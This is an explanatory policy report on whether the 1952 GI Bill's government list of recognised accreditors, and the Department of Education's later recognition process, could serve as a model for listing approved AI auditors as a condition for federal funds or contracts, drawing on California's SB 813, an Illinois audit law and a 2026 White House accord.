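# Government lists of recognised AI auditors as a condition for federal money: the 1952 GI Bill model and its fit

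## What is a list of recognised evaluators, and why consider one for AI?

A list of recognised evaluators is a government's published list of private organisations whose judgments its own programmes will rely on. The United States has kept one for higher education since 1952, when a law on benefits for Korean War veterans required the federal Commissioner of Education to publish the names of reliable accreditors, private bodies that judge whether a college or course meets their standards. A college now needs approval from a listed accreditor before its students can use federal grants and loans there. A similar scheme for artificial intelligence would limit certain federal funds or contracts to AI systems or developers that a listed auditor had examined and passed.

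The arrangement has four parties. A government body examines an evaluator and, if it finds the evaluator reliable, recognises it and adds it to the list. The evaluator applies its own standards to a college and approves or rejects it. An approved college may then take part in a public programme, and the agency that runs the programme pays. The same agency can both recognise evaluators and pay, as the Department of Education does for student grants and loans under Title IV of the Higher Education Act of 1965. Separate agencies can also fill these roles, as when the Department of Veterans Affairs pays for veterans' courses but relies on the Department of Education's list. In an AI version, one agency with technical staff might recognise auditors while the military, the health agencies and other buyers relied on its choices.

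The list names only evaluators, not the colleges or AI developers they evaluate. A college qualifies if a listed accreditor approves it and it meets certain other conditions, and an AI developer would qualify if a listed auditor passed it. The government therefore vouches only for the evaluator, and never declares that a given college is good or a given AI system safe. California's SB 813, a 2026 law on AI auditors, makes the same separation explicit by requiring the state agency that writes the criteria for choosing auditors to post a notice that publishing them does not endorse any AI system (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The drawback is that if the government lists a lax evaluator, colleges or developers that should have failed can qualify.

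Governments accept that risk mainly because they are short of people. Checking several dozen evaluators takes far fewer staff than checking several thousand colleges, and expertise in AI is scarcer in government than expertise in teaching. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of the shortage. The federal standards institute, NIST, tested facial recognition software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. An outside audit finally drew attention to them, and the software turned out to be up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. When the Food and Drug Administration assessed medical devices that use AI, it largely deferred to the manufacturers' own benchmarks.

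A list of recognised evaluators is one of several ways to have outsiders assess AI systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) describes other proposals, including a single independent testing body, a government office that approves AI systems before release, and outside assessors who work inside the AI companies. Unlike all of these, a list lets private evaluators compete while the government keeps a say over who they are.

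### The roles, and the trouble with "accreditation"

Technical certification has a similar structure, in which private certifiers check products or companies against published standards and an accreditation body checks the certifiers. The table compares the roles. Its last column is partly hypothetical because no federal list of AI auditors exists.

| Role | College accreditation | Technical certification | AI auditing |
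|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the evaluator | Department of Education | Accreditation body | A government agency (in California, the Government Operations Agency) |
| Evaluator | Accreditor | Certifier | AI auditor; in California, an "independent verification organization" (IVO) once the state has designated it |
| Subject of the evaluation | College or course | Product, or a company's management system | AI system, or its developer's practices |
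| Favourable result | Accreditation | Certificate | AI audit certification |
| What the result opens | Federal student aid and veterans' benefits | Mostly customers' confidence, sometimes a contract | Federal funds or contracts, if a law made them conditional |

The word "accreditation" means different things in higher education and technical certification. In higher education, an evaluator accredits a college that has passed its inspection. In technical certification, a higher body accredits the evaluator itself, giving it the right to carry out inspections.

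Both vocabularies appear in AI policy, and auditors more often use the technical one. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes the assessment firm Schellman as a provider of "accredited AI assurance". The phrase means that another body has vouched for Schellman, not that Schellman's clients passed. A proposal to "accredit AI companies" would thus set up a quite different office from a proposal to "accredit AI auditors". American education law avoids this confusion by using a separate word, "recognition", for the government's decision about the evaluator.

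### Registers, selective lists, licences and funding gates

Four instruments are easy to confuse here, partly because each of them can produce a web page with auditors' names on it.

A register lists who is in the business, and anyone who supplies the required details and pays the fee may join. Customers can look up an auditor's name and number, and the state has an address for complaints and can strike off an auditor after misconduct. Registration doesn't show whether an auditor is competent, because nobody tested that on entry.

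For a selective list, the government sets criteria, evaluators apply, and some of them fail. Under SB 813, which creates a list of this kind, the state agency must consider, among other things, whether an applicant has staff with enough technical expertise and whether it is independent of the companies it assesses. The agency must also work out when to suspend or end a designation. A selective list can separate good auditors from poor ones if the criteria are sound, but it doesn't require companies to be audited. SB 813 explicitly says that nobody has to engage an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of developing or deploying AI in California, and the office of Senator McNerney, which steered the bill, calls the framework voluntary. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by Fathom, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, says companies would opt in to gain a "trusted signal" and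 legal clarity. The legal benefit in the statute is modest. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

A licence makes it unlawful to do the work without permission, as with the licences that states require of accountants. It binds auditors who would ignore a voluntary list, and losing it threatens their livelihood. But it does not oblige anyone to buy an audit, and it is only as demanding as its entry conditions, which can be low, as California's other 2026 law on the subject shows. According to the legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must open a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, and from that date no unregistered person may offer, sell or conduct the audits that the law covers. This ban has the force of a licence, but the digest mentions no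 test of skill for registration, only information to provide, a fee, and rules of conduct to follow afterwards. Registration, though compulsory, is therefore not proof of expertise.

A funding gate is a rule that money or contracts go only to those whom a listed evaluator has approved, which gives colleges or AI developers a reason to seek approval. A developer that does not want federal money can remain unaudited. This makes a gate easier to defend politically than requiring every developer to be audited, but useless against a company that can do without the government's business. A gate also cannot make auditors competent. If the rule required only "an independent audit", without a list of recognised auditors, it would reward whichever developer found the most lenient one.

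The 1952 model combines a selective list of evaluators with a condition on federal funding. The list provides some assurance of quality, while the funding condition creates demand for evaluation. California has ordered the selection of auditors without adding a funding condition. Illinois has started with demand instead, by legally requiring large AI developers to undergo audits.

Auditors need a standard to measure against and a right to see the evidence, and none of these instruments provides either. Raji and colleagues compared audit systems in fields including finance, environmental protection, transport and healthcare. Nearly all the systems had specific standards, and every one had some way to give auditors access to confidential information. Outsiders who examine AI products have found such access hard to get. Even with an excellent list of AI auditors, a government could learn little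 from their audits if developers decided what the auditors saw.

### What an AI audit examines

The narrowest AI audit looks at a single system in a particular use. The European Union's AI Act calls for a "conformity assessment" of systems used to underwrite loans, decide on social benefits or determine medical care, Fortune (2026) reported, and a 2021 New York City law requires audits of AI tools used in hiring. A second type examines a company's management processes, such as who signs off on changes, how staff record failures and who can access customers' data. SOC 2 examinations, in which accountants report on a technology company's controls, are of this type, and Desai describes a new offering that pairs them with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. A third type examines how frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, handle severe risks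 across their models and security. AVERI, a non-profit institute founded by a former OpenAI policy chief, launched with a proposed scale of "AI Assurance Levels" for these audits. Level 1 involves some outside testing with limited access, much like what the large developers already allow, and the top level would involve continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

An organisation that is good at one of these may be poor at another. Desai points out that technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to test governance and internal controls, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess everything. A list would need to state which kinds of evaluation each auditor is recognised for, because the label "AI auditor" alone would hide this difference. In college accreditation, this is called the "scope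 of recognition".

The scope of an audit matters just as much to whoever reads the result. The facial recognition company Clearview AI advertised itself as "100% accurate" based on a method borrowed from the American Civil Liberties Union. But the lawsuits against it, as Raji and colleagues note, were about where it got its pictures of people's faces, which even a flawless accuracy test would not have addressed.

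Audits also differ in who conducts them. In the usual convention, as Raji and colleagues describe it, a company conducts a first-party audit of its own products. A customer, or someone the customer hires, conducts a second-party audit to check that a supplier has kept to its contract. An ostensibly independent organisation conducts a third-party audit against standards fixed in advance. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) treats independence as a matter of degree, with advantages at both ends. A company's own staff have the best access and can be thorough, while an outsider with no stake in the result is easier to believe.

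An audit required for government contracts would not fit neatly into these categories. The government is the customer, as in a second-party audit, but under the college model the developer would choose and pay the auditor. Some people would not call that "external" oversight. SB 813 allows an IVO to take payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the findings.

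### Audits promised, auditors undefined

This now matters beyond specialists because AI developers have begun to promise outside audits and a state has begun to require them. In September 2026, leading AI companies agreed in an accord with the White House to work with "independent auditors" on whether their systems operate as their designers intended, as The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported. On 3 December, six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges remain voluntary, and Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline to finish. An Illinois law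 of July 2026 requires large developers to have an independent third party audit their compliance every year from 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as the first of its kind in any state.

The accord does not define who may carry out the audits. Desai objects that it also does not specify what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the objection is still valid. A developer could today hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, agree on a narrow scope, and report that it had honoured the accord. California's criteria for designating auditors are not due until 1 January 2028, a year after the six companies' deadline for hiring auditors.

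## What did the 1952 GI Bill require, and what was it meant to fix?

The first GI Bill, the Servicemen's Readjustment Act of 1944, paid for veterans of the Second World War to study or train for a job. The federal government spent $14.5 billion on educating 8 million of them between 1944 and 1951, according to Flores (2015) of the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. A school needed only the approval of an agency in its state to receive this money. The Veterans Administration (VA) then paid the veteran's tuition directly to the school, up to a maximum.

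### Abuses under the 1944 law

Many people opened schools mainly to collect these payments. Whitman (2017), in *Truman, Eisenhower, and the First GI Bill Scandal*, describes owners who charged the most tuition the VA would pay, falsified their spending and attendance records, and billed for students who had never enrolled. The number of for-profit schools tripled in five years, and by some accounts 9,000 to 13,000 of them trained veterans at least briefly. About 3 million veterans used their benefits at trade, business and correspondence schools, compared with 2.2 million at four-year colleges.

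Veterans had little reason to complain, since the training cost them nothing. Some signed up for television repair courses and dropped out once they had the free television that came with enrolment. State approval should have caught the worst schools, but staff of a presidential commission found in 1956 that many state education departments had too few people even for their ordinary duties in 1944. Approval standards varied widely and in some states were "practically nonexistent".

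Official investigations began around 1950. In January 1950 the VA's head, Carl Gray, reported that the VA had found irregular or questionable practices at 1,237 schools, 963 of them for-profit. That is about one for every eight of the 7,500 or more for-profit schools then on the VA's approval lists, although some of the 963 may already have closed. Gray also counted 329 schools that had lost their "accreditation", 299 of them for-profit. He may have meant state approval, since the state offices that approved veterans' training were originally called "State Accrediting" agencies, according to the National Association of State Approving Agencies.

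A House select committee then investigated, led by Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat and decorated veteran. Over thirteen months it compiled files on 258 for-profit schools and asked the General Accounting Office, Congress's own auditor, to survey veterans' training in six states. The auditors found that newer for-profit schools relied on advertising that was often misleading and full of "extravagant, unjustifiable claims". In February 1952 the committee reported that about fifty court cases had ended in convictions for fraud and abuse, and about ninety similar cases were pending. It concluded that "hundreds of millions of dollars" had been spent on worthless training, and that VA policy had let new schools "virtually write their own charges against the Treasurer of the United States".

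Hundreds of millions would be only a few per cent of the $14.5 billion, but the losses were concentrated in one kind of school. Veterans Education Success (2019), an advocacy group for student veterans, notes that the 1956 commission chaired by General Omar Bradley reaffirmed Teague's main findings. The commission cited an estimate that only 20 per cent of the 1,677,000 veterans who attended for-profit schools completed their courses. Some of the others may have left for a job, and the commission had no reliable figures on how many graduates found work in the trade they had studied.

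Congress first tried to fix the 1944 law without relying on private accreditors. It stopped paying for hobby courses in 1948. In July 1950 it barred payments for new enrolments at most private schools that had operated for less than a year. It also required a for-profit school to apply in writing, and the state to then investigate it, if the number of students paying their own tuition was below 25 or a quarter of the total, whichever was larger.

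### How the 1952 Act approved courses

By 1952 the first GI Bill was running out and soldiers were coming home from Korea, so Congress needed a new law in any case. The House passed the *Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1952* by 361 votes to 1, and it took effect on 16 July.

Under the Act, a veteran chose a course and applied to the VA for an allowance. The VA could pay only if the state approving agency or the VA's own Administrator had approved the course. Congress asked each governor to name a state approving agency, and gave the job to the VA wherever a state declined. The VA could reimburse the agencies for salaries and travel, but the Act barred federal officials from exercising "any supervision or control, whatsoever" over the agencies or the schools.

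Section 253 let a state agency approve a course without a full investigation on any of four grounds. One was accreditation by a nationally recognised accreditor. The other three did not involve accreditors: the state education department gave credit for the course towards a high school diploma, the department accepted it towards a teacher's certificate or degree, or the course ran under the federal vocational education laws.

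The same section required the Commissioner of Education to publish "a list of nationally recognized accrediting agencies and associations" that "he determines to be reliable authority as to the quality of training" at a school. State agencies could choose whether to use the list, since the law said they "may, upon concurrence, utilize" the accreditation of those bodies when approving courses. "Upon concurrence" apparently meant that a state agency had to agree with the accreditor's judgment before relying on it. Congress did not define "reliable authority" or give the Commissioner criteria for identifying one.

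A course that met none of the four grounds could still qualify under section 254, which was open to public and private schools, for-profit or not. The school applied in writing with certified copies of its catalogue, which had to cover twelve items, including the grading rules, a full schedule of fees, the refund policy and the hours for each subject. The state agency then investigated the school against fourteen criteria, the last of which was anything else the agency thought necessary. It had to find, for instance, that the course matched similar courses elsewhere in the state in quality and length, that the teachers were adequately qualified and that the school was financially sound. It also had to ask the Federal Trade Commission whether the school was under an order to stop misleading advertising.

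Accreditation continued to save trouble after approval, as the table shows.

| | Accredited course | Unaccredited course |
|---|---|---|
| What the school submitted | A copy of its catalogue | A written application and a certified catalogue covering twelve items |
| What the state agency had to find | That the school kept records of veterans' progress and gave credit for earlier training | That the school met thirteen listed criteria and any the agency added |
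| What the veteran certified to receive the allowance | Enrolment in the course and pursuit of it | Actual attendance |
| Absences | The school's own rules applied | No allowance for absences beyond 30 days in twelve months |
| Cap on the share of subsidised students | None | 85 per cent, for courses below college level at privately owned schools |

### Was accreditation compulsory?

Many later accounts describe the 1952 Act as stricter than it was. Flores (2018) writes in *A Legislative History of the Federal Government's Reliance on Accreditation* that the Act "required that institutions receiving GI Bill funds be accredited", and Education Next adds that the accreditor had to be on the official list. The statute contains no such rule. A table in Flores's own fact sheet describes the "lengthy process" by which state agencies could approve unaccredited schools. New America's *Higher Education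 Accreditation* is closer to the statute, describing the list as a tool that state approval agencies used.

The 1952 list therefore gave schools an easier route to federal money, but they could also qualify without it. Schools that took this route avoided the investigation and the attendance checks, and many private trade schools also avoided the enrolment cap. The laws of the 1960s are a much better precedent for a rule that denies federal money to anyone without a listed auditor.

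### The Act's other safeguards

Congress also attacked the abuses directly with an 85 per cent cap, which barred new veterans from an unaccredited trade course if more than that share of its students had any of their tuition paid by the VA or the school. Counting the school's own subsidies stopped owners from meeting the cap by giving free places to non-veterans. The cap was a rough market test, because at least some students had to think the course worth their own money. Teague's committee had wanted a tougher rule requiring non-veterans to make up at least 25 per cent of enrolment, but the two Houses settled on the 85 per cent cap in the U.S. House of Representatives' conference report (1952).

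Another rule kept veterans out of courses that had run for less than two years, double the waiting period set in 1950. Public schools were exempt, and so were established schools that added a course similar to their existing ones. The rule made it hard to open a school just to collect veterans' benefits, since the owner would first have to run it for two years with other students.

The biggest change was that the VA stopped paying tuition to schools and instead paid each full-time student a monthly allowance of $110 for a veteran with no dependants and up to $160 for one with several. The allowance had to cover tuition, books and living costs, so a veteran who chose an overpriced course had less left for rent. The VA could also cut off new enrolments at a school that charged veterans more than other students.

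The law also had rules against corruption. A VA or Office of Education employee who had a financial interest in a for-profit school that was training veterans faced dismissal, and a state agency that employed anyone with such an interest risked losing its federal reimbursement. False claims carried a fine of up to $5,000 or three years in prison. The conflict-of-interest section covered only public officials, so an accreditor could take money from the schools it judged.

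Whitman mostly credits the end of direct tuition payments, after which the for-profit sector "stopped expanding almost overnight". That is plausible, but the other restrictions began at the same time, and the large wartime generation of students was finishing its studies. Nobody can say how much each change contributed. The list of accreditors probably contributed least, given which ones its first version left out.

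### How the first list was made

The Office of Education could not examine accreditors in any detail in 1952. According to Whitman, Commissioner Earl McGrath published the names of the accreditors already in the Office's directory. In practice, an accreditor qualified if the Office had already heard of it and thought it worth including. Whitman does not say how many accreditors were on that first list and mentions no written criteria.

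A later count gives some idea of the scale. Kaplin and Philip (1966), in *The Legal Status of the Educational Accrediting Agency*, counted six regional associations, each accrediting whole colleges in one part of the country, and about thirty professional bodies accrediting programmes in single fields such as law or nursing. At least one of the original entries, the American Bar Association's council on legal education, survives. The U.S. Department of Education's *Institutional Accrediting Agencies* still gives 1952 as its date of initial listing.

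These bodies were much older than the list. Colleges had founded the first of them in the late 1800s, as voluntary membership associations, to set standards for curricula and degrees. Kaplin and Philip describe the routine most of them followed by the 1960s. The association set minimum standards, and the college wrote an analysis of itself. A visiting team, mostly professors and administrators from other accredited colleges, then spent two or three days there. Finally, a committee decided whether to accredit the college, which could appeal. In 1950, college presidents had also set up a private body to check the accreditors, the National Commission on Accrediting, because the number of accreditors was growing and colleges found it almost impossible to satisfy them all.

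The federal government had once tried to evaluate colleges itself. In the early 1900s its Bureau of Education sorted them into four classes by how well their graduates did in master's programmes. Colleges objected so strongly that President Taft withheld the list, and President Wilson also refused to release it. Relying on private accreditors let Congress avoid another such dispute and the cost of hiring inspectors.

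The 1952 GI Bill also gave a public role to accreditors that answered to the colleges they judged. Veterans Education Success' *Understanding College Accreditations Current Weaknesses Through a Historical Lens* (2026) points out that accreditors claim to be "separate and independent" while college executives hold most of their board seats. This arrangement did limited harm in 1952, because the accreditors on the list mostly judged established colleges, and most of the scandals had been at other schools.

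McGrath's list omitted several new associations that accredited for-profit trade schools. He reportedly feared that listing them would let in diploma mills along with legitimate schools. Trade schools therefore had no listed accreditor of their own until the late 1950s, and most presumably had to go through the state investigation. If so, the early list did little to stop fraud directly, but it could spare state agencies from reviewing reputable colleges and leave them more time for the schools that needed watching.

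### How later laws turned the list into a gate

Congress reused the 1952 wording when it created new benefits. Lawyers at the U.S. Department of Veterans Affairs later traced section 253 into a 1956 law for war orphans and the veterans' law of 1966. *Public Law 88-126* (1963) repeated the sentence about the list almost word for word and kept the separate route for unaccredited courses.

The Higher Education Act of 1965 offered federal grants and loans to students who had never served in the military. It covered public and non-profit colleges and required accreditation by an agency that the Commissioner had approved. An unaccredited college could qualify mainly by persuading the Commissioner that it would meet a recognised accreditor's standards within a reasonable time, or by showing that three accredited colleges accepted its credits. Both exceptions depended on the accreditors' judgment.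 A state agency could not qualify an unaccredited college by investigating it and finding it sound, as it could under the GI Bill.

If no recognised accreditor covered a category of school, Congress let the Commissioner appoint an expert committee to write standards and decide which schools met them. A separate 1965 law on loans for vocational students also allowed approval by a state agency in some cases. In 1972 Congress opened federal grants to students at accredited for-profit trade schools, and new accreditors formed to meet the demand. Flores writes that many of them had no history of trying to improve the schools they accredited.

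The first GI Bill cost roughly $2 billion a year, before adjusting for inflation. The grants and loans that now depend on recognised accreditors total more than $100 billion a year, according to a 2026 rule proposal from the U.S. Department of Education. Congress first told the Commissioner to find reliable accreditors in 1952, but it did not spell out what it expected of them until 1992.

Kaplin and Philip observed in 1966 that recognition had become a source of power, since the Commissioner could influence an accreditor merely by threatening to leave it off the list. They thought Congress had meant recognition only as a practical step in running its programmes. The law professor Matthew Finkin later argued in *The Unfolding Tendency in the Federal Relationship to Private Accreditation* that the government's reliance on accreditors had gradually turned them into "extensions of the State".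 Both readings fit the record. Congress relied on private judgments because they were cheap and politically safe, but as more money came to depend on them, it became harder for the government not to interfere with the accreditors.

### Four conditions to check for AI

The 1952 model depended on circumstances that may not hold for AI, most obviously that evaluators already existed. McGrath could copy a directory because accreditors had been inspecting colleges for decades under their own standards and procedures, and colleges had joined them without any federal money at stake. He left out new evaluators, such as those for trade schools. To check whether AI has established evaluators, one would count the organisations that have already completed relevant audits, and ask whether they used published standards and whether anyone has tested their results.

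People also broadly agreed on what an accreditor should evaluate. Regional associations judged the whole college, and professional bodies judged a programme within it. The Act defined a "course", and the catalogue described what the state agency was approving. Courses also changed slowly enough for a two-year waiting period to make sense. For AI, this condition fails if two competent auditors could accept the same assignment and examine different things. A law would have to specify which type of audit it requires and how long the result stays valid once the developer changes the system.

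Schools also found the money hard to refuse. Veterans on the GI Bill made up 49 per cent of all students in American higher education in 1947, by the National Association of State Approving Agencies' figures, though the share was probably lower by 1952. Some trade schools had hardly any other income. An AI developer's ability to refuse would depend on how much revenue it would lose by refusing an audit and how easily it could replace that revenue with private customers. A developer that earns 2 per cent of its income from the government could refuse much more easily than a college where half the students are veterans.

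Finally, under the Act, a school that no listed accreditor covered could ask the state to investigate it, and the federal government helped pay for the investigators. This fallback probably allowed McGrath to keep doubtful accreditors off the list, since leaving them out did not cut off every school they served from federal money. Without a fallback, an agency that finds no good auditor for some type of AI system must either list a weak one or exclude every developer of such systems from federal work. So the last thing to check is whether a public body could assess those developers itself, and whether it has the staff to do so.

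## How does the Department of Education decide which accreditors to list?

Commissioner McGrath could fill the first list in 1952 from a directory. The list has since grown to several dozen accreditors, which together control access to more than $100 billion a year in federal student aid. The U.S. Department of Education estimated in February 2026 that a new accreditor needs four to five years to get onto it.

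Congress set the main criteria in section 496 of the Higher Education Act (*Recognition of accrediting agency or association* in the U.S. Code). The Department has added detail in its regulations at 34 CFR Part 602 (*The Secretary's Recognition of Accrediting Agencies* in the eCFR). Much of the current procedure dates from 2020, and a new version takes effect on 1 July 2027.

### One application from start to finish

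A new accreditor for whole colleges needs written standards, trained reviewers and at least one college willing to go through its process. Willing colleges are hard to find, because its approval brings them no federal money until the Department recognises the accreditor. Its first clients are therefore likely to be colleges that already have a listed accreditor and will accept a second review.

The accreditor then sends the Department a petition containing its standards, its policy manual, evidence that it follows both, and the scope of recognition it wants, such as colleges that award degrees up to master's level. It must attach letters of support from at least three colleges or programmes, three educators and, where relevant, three employers or practitioners. At least one college must also state in writing that it intends to use the new accreditor for access to a federal programme, now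 or later.

Department staff return the petition if the accreditor fails the basic eligibility rules. Otherwise they announce the petition in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and invite the public to comment on whether the accreditor meets the criteria. They read the comments and any complaints or lawsuits, go through the accreditor's files on individual colleges, and watch it at work, for instance when it meets to vote on colleges. Their draft analysis lists possible failings, and the accreditor can reply with corrections or new documents. The final analysis includes a recommendation.

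The petition next goes to the National Advisory Committee on Institutional Quality and Integrity (NACIQI). At a public hearing, staff present their analysis, the accreditor answers questions, outsiders may speak, and the committee votes on a recommendation, which is not binding. The Secretary of Education, the House and the Senate each appoint six of the committee's 18 members. Until 2008 the Secretary chose all of them. The change made the committee harder for one administration to control.

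The Secretary designates a "senior Department official" to make the decision. The official can recognise the accreditor for up to five years, demand follow-up reports on weak points, or refuse. If an accreditor already on the list falls short, it can get up to 12 months to correct the problem.

The accreditor can appeal to the Secretary, and the appeal suspends the decision until the Secretary rules. It can then sue in federal court, but a lawsuit does not suspend the Secretary's ruling unless the judge orders it. Judges ordinarily ask whether the Department followed the law and gave reasons that fit the evidence, and they leave it to the Department to assess the accreditor's quality. Removal can still be slow. The dispute over ACICS, which accredited mainly for-profit colleges, ran from 2016 to 2022.

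| Stage | Who acts | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility check | Department staff | 60 days (a target set in 2026) |
| Review of the petition | Department staff | Typically two to three years in the past; the target is now 6 to 12 months |
| Reply to the draft analysis | Accreditor | At least 180 days allowed |
| Final analysis | Department staff | At least 30 days before the hearing |
| Written comments after the hearing | Accreditor and staff | 10 business days |
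| Decision | Senior Department official | Within 90 days of the hearing |
| Appeal | Accreditor | Notice within 10 business days, full appeal within 30 days |
| Court review | Federal judge | No fixed limit |
| Renewal application | Accreditor | 24 months before recognition expires |

Because of the 24-month rule, an accreditor with a full five-year term has to apply again after three years. The American Bar Association's council on legal education, for example, is listed as last recognised in 2021 and due for its next review in 2026.

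The 2026 targets come from a statement by the U.S. Department of Education (2026), which also counted only four new accreditors for Title IV purposes since 1999. In February 2026, the Department changed how it interprets its rule on experience. New accreditors previously had to work for two years before they could apply. CHEA (2026), the colleges' own association for accreditation, explains that they can now apply earlier, but the Department still cannot recognise them until the two years have passed. The Department can therefore review an application during the waiting period.

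### What an accreditor must show

The Department recognises an accreditor only if some federal programme requires that accreditor's approval. This requirement, which the Department calls the "federal link", ties the list to public money. Accreditors whose approval brings only prestige do not qualify, however good they are. Under the 2027 rules, a new accreditor will lose its recognition if no college or programme has relied on it for federal purposes within two years.

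The same rules replace the two years of prior work with a lighter test. An accreditor may apply once it legally exists, has adopted standards and procedures, and has an application from one college or programme. It must have accredited at least one before the Department can recognise it. The Department argues in its August proposal, *Accreditation, Innovation, and Modernization* (2026), that the statute never mentioned two years and that the requirement kept competitors out. Section 496 does require "experience", however, and one decision about one college is very little. Staff cannot tell from it whether the accreditor treats weak colleges differently from strong ones, or ever rejects any.

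Most accreditors must be "separate and independent" from any related trade association. Without this rule, a nursing accreditor could serve nurses' interests by demanding longer courses, which keep newcomers out of the profession and keep wages up. The association may not choose the people who make accreditation decisions, and at least one in seven of those people must represent the public. The accreditor must also collect its own dues and set its own budget. The new rules also ban it from sharing staff, equipment or computer systems with the association and, from July 2028, from having offices in the same building.

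None of this separates accreditors from the colleges they judge, whose executives still hold most of the board seats. The statute even requires most accreditors to have a "voluntary membership", which usually consists of the colleges or programmes themselves. Accreditors must guard against individual conflicts of interest, such as a dean voting on their own college, but the criteria do not address the interest all members share in lenient treatment.

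The rules require reviewers to be trained, knowledgeable and "qualified by education or experience", but set no examination or minimum number of years. Until July 2027, an accreditor of whole colleges must also include academics and administrators among its reviewers and decision-makers, and an accreditor of single programmes must include educators and practitioners or employers. New rules then stop requiring these groups and make peer review optional. The Department says accreditors should be free to use experts who are not "peers" in the strict sense.

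An accreditor's standards must cover ten subjects:

- student achievement
- curricula
- faculty
- facilities and equipment
- finances and administration
- student support
- recruiting, admissions and advertising
- the length and objectives of programmes
- student complaints
- compliance with the rules on federal aid

The accreditor decides what counts as good enough in each area. For student achievement, for instance, it may look at completion, licensing examinations and job placement "as appropriate". One accreditor could require that 70 per cent of students finish, while another sets no figure.

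After approving a college, the accreditor has to monitor it through regular reviews, financial information and yearly enrolment figures. If the college breaks a standard, the accreditor must act against it or set a deadline for it to comply. Since 2020 that deadline has been four years or one and a half times the length of the college's longest programme, whichever is shorter. Earlier rules allowed two years at most for long programmes, unless the accreditor found good cause to extend. A student could now complete a bachelor's degree at a college that was out of compliance throughout.

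Colleges have rights against accreditors too. An accreditor must put its requirements in writing, describe any failings, consider the college's reply and offer an appeal to a separate panel, where the college may bring a lawyer. A college must also try arbitration before it sues over a loss of accreditation. The new rules make that arbitration non-binding unless both sides agree otherwise, according to a summary by Penn Hill Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm. The rules also stop requiring the self-study, a report in which a college assesses itself before a visit. These protections make arbitrary decisions less likely, but they give a failing college several ways to delay.

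### What the Department may not decide

Section 496 forbids the Secretary to add criteria that the section does not require. It also bars any regulation "with respect to the standards of an accrediting agency" on the ten subjects, and any criteria that prescribe how accreditors should measure student achievement. The Department can therefore refuse an accreditor that has no standard on student achievement or applies its standard inconsistently. It can ask, in general terms, whether the standards are rigorous, but it cannot set a minimum graduation rate for colleges, such as 50%.

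Congress added the strictest of these limits in 2008, after a fight with the Department. In 2007, officials under Secretary Margaret Spellings had tried to make accreditors set measurable benchmarks for student achievement. Colleges and their allies in Congress saw this as indirect federal control of teaching, because a Department that could set accreditors' standards could decide what every college dependent on student aid had to teach. Congress had acted on much the same concern in 1952, when it barred federal officials from supervising schools.

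The limits protect colleges from political pressure, but they also mean that recognition mostly tests an accreditor's procedures. Being listed shows that an accreditor has standards, follows them and treats colleges fairly. It is much weaker evidence that the standards are high enough, because the Department would find it hard to reject an accreditor that consistently applied a low pass mark.

### How the work is divided

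Accreditation is only one condition for federal student aid, as the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Accreditation of Higher Education in the United States* (2017) explains. A college also needs its state's permission to operate and certification from the Department. People in higher education call the three parties the "triad". States license colleges and handle consumer complaints, accreditors judge academic quality, and the Department protects the public's money.

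The Department itself runs several checks that need no judgment about teaching. It uses each private college's audited accounts to calculate a financial score from −1 to 3. A college that scores below 1.5 may have to accept closer monitoring or post a letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to cover losses if the college closes. The Department also tests whether a college can administer aid properly, for example by returning the aid money of students who drop out. A college can lose access to aid if too many former students default on their loans, normally 30 per cent or more in three successive years. A for-profit college may draw no more than 90 per cent of its revenue from federal education funds, a limit that derives from the 85 per cent cap of 1952.

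These checks use figures that the Department can demand and verify itself, and they apply whichever accreditor a college has chosen. They limit the harm a lax accreditor can do, but several reveal problems late. Loan defaults, for instance, appear only years after a student enrols. Accreditors must also have standards on finances, so responsibilities overlap and each party may assume that another is watching.

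### From regional monopolies to competition

For most of the list's history, a college's location largely determined its accreditor, because each regional association worked only in its own group of states. A 2019 Department rule ended this arrangement in July 2020, according to a notice by the U.S. Department of Education (2026). Accreditors could then work anywhere in the country, and colleges could apply to any that would accept them.

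The Department now says that the number of colleges that changed accreditors after 2020 was "fairly low", and blames the cost of switching and the risk to a college's aid. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14279, which told the Department to resume recognising new accreditors. It also called for accreditors to require colleges to use data on student outcomes in each programme, and to support "intellectual diversity" among faculty. A week later the Department made switching easier. It has since awarded nearly $15 million to help new accreditors get started and to help colleges change or obtain accreditation.

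Officials then rewrote Part 602. A committee representing colleges, accreditors, students and others met for nine days in April and May 2026 and reached consensus, which under its rules meant only that nobody dissented. The members representing students and veterans abstained (American Council on Education, 2026). *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (Spitalniak, 2026) reports that the Department published the proposal in August and released the final rule on 29 October with "no substantive changes". It had answered more than 7,000 comments in just over a month. The Department probably hurried because a rule issued before 1 November could take effect the following July. Accreditors may opt in from 1 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Adds Reviews of Campus Academic Freedom and Intellectual Diversity Policies* (2026).

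Under the new rule, a college may change accreditors unless the Secretary finds that it is trying to evade the law, escape oversight, obtain aid dishonestly or otherwise undermine the aid programmes. Previously, the college had to get its reasons approved. Accreditors must keep down the costs they impose on colleges, examine results for each programme, and consider each college's policies on academic freedom and intellectual diversity. They may not enforce what the administration regards as illegal diversity, equity and inclusion requirements. Recognition also creates no entitlement to stay on the list. The Department says this provision will protect it if a rejected accreditor sues.

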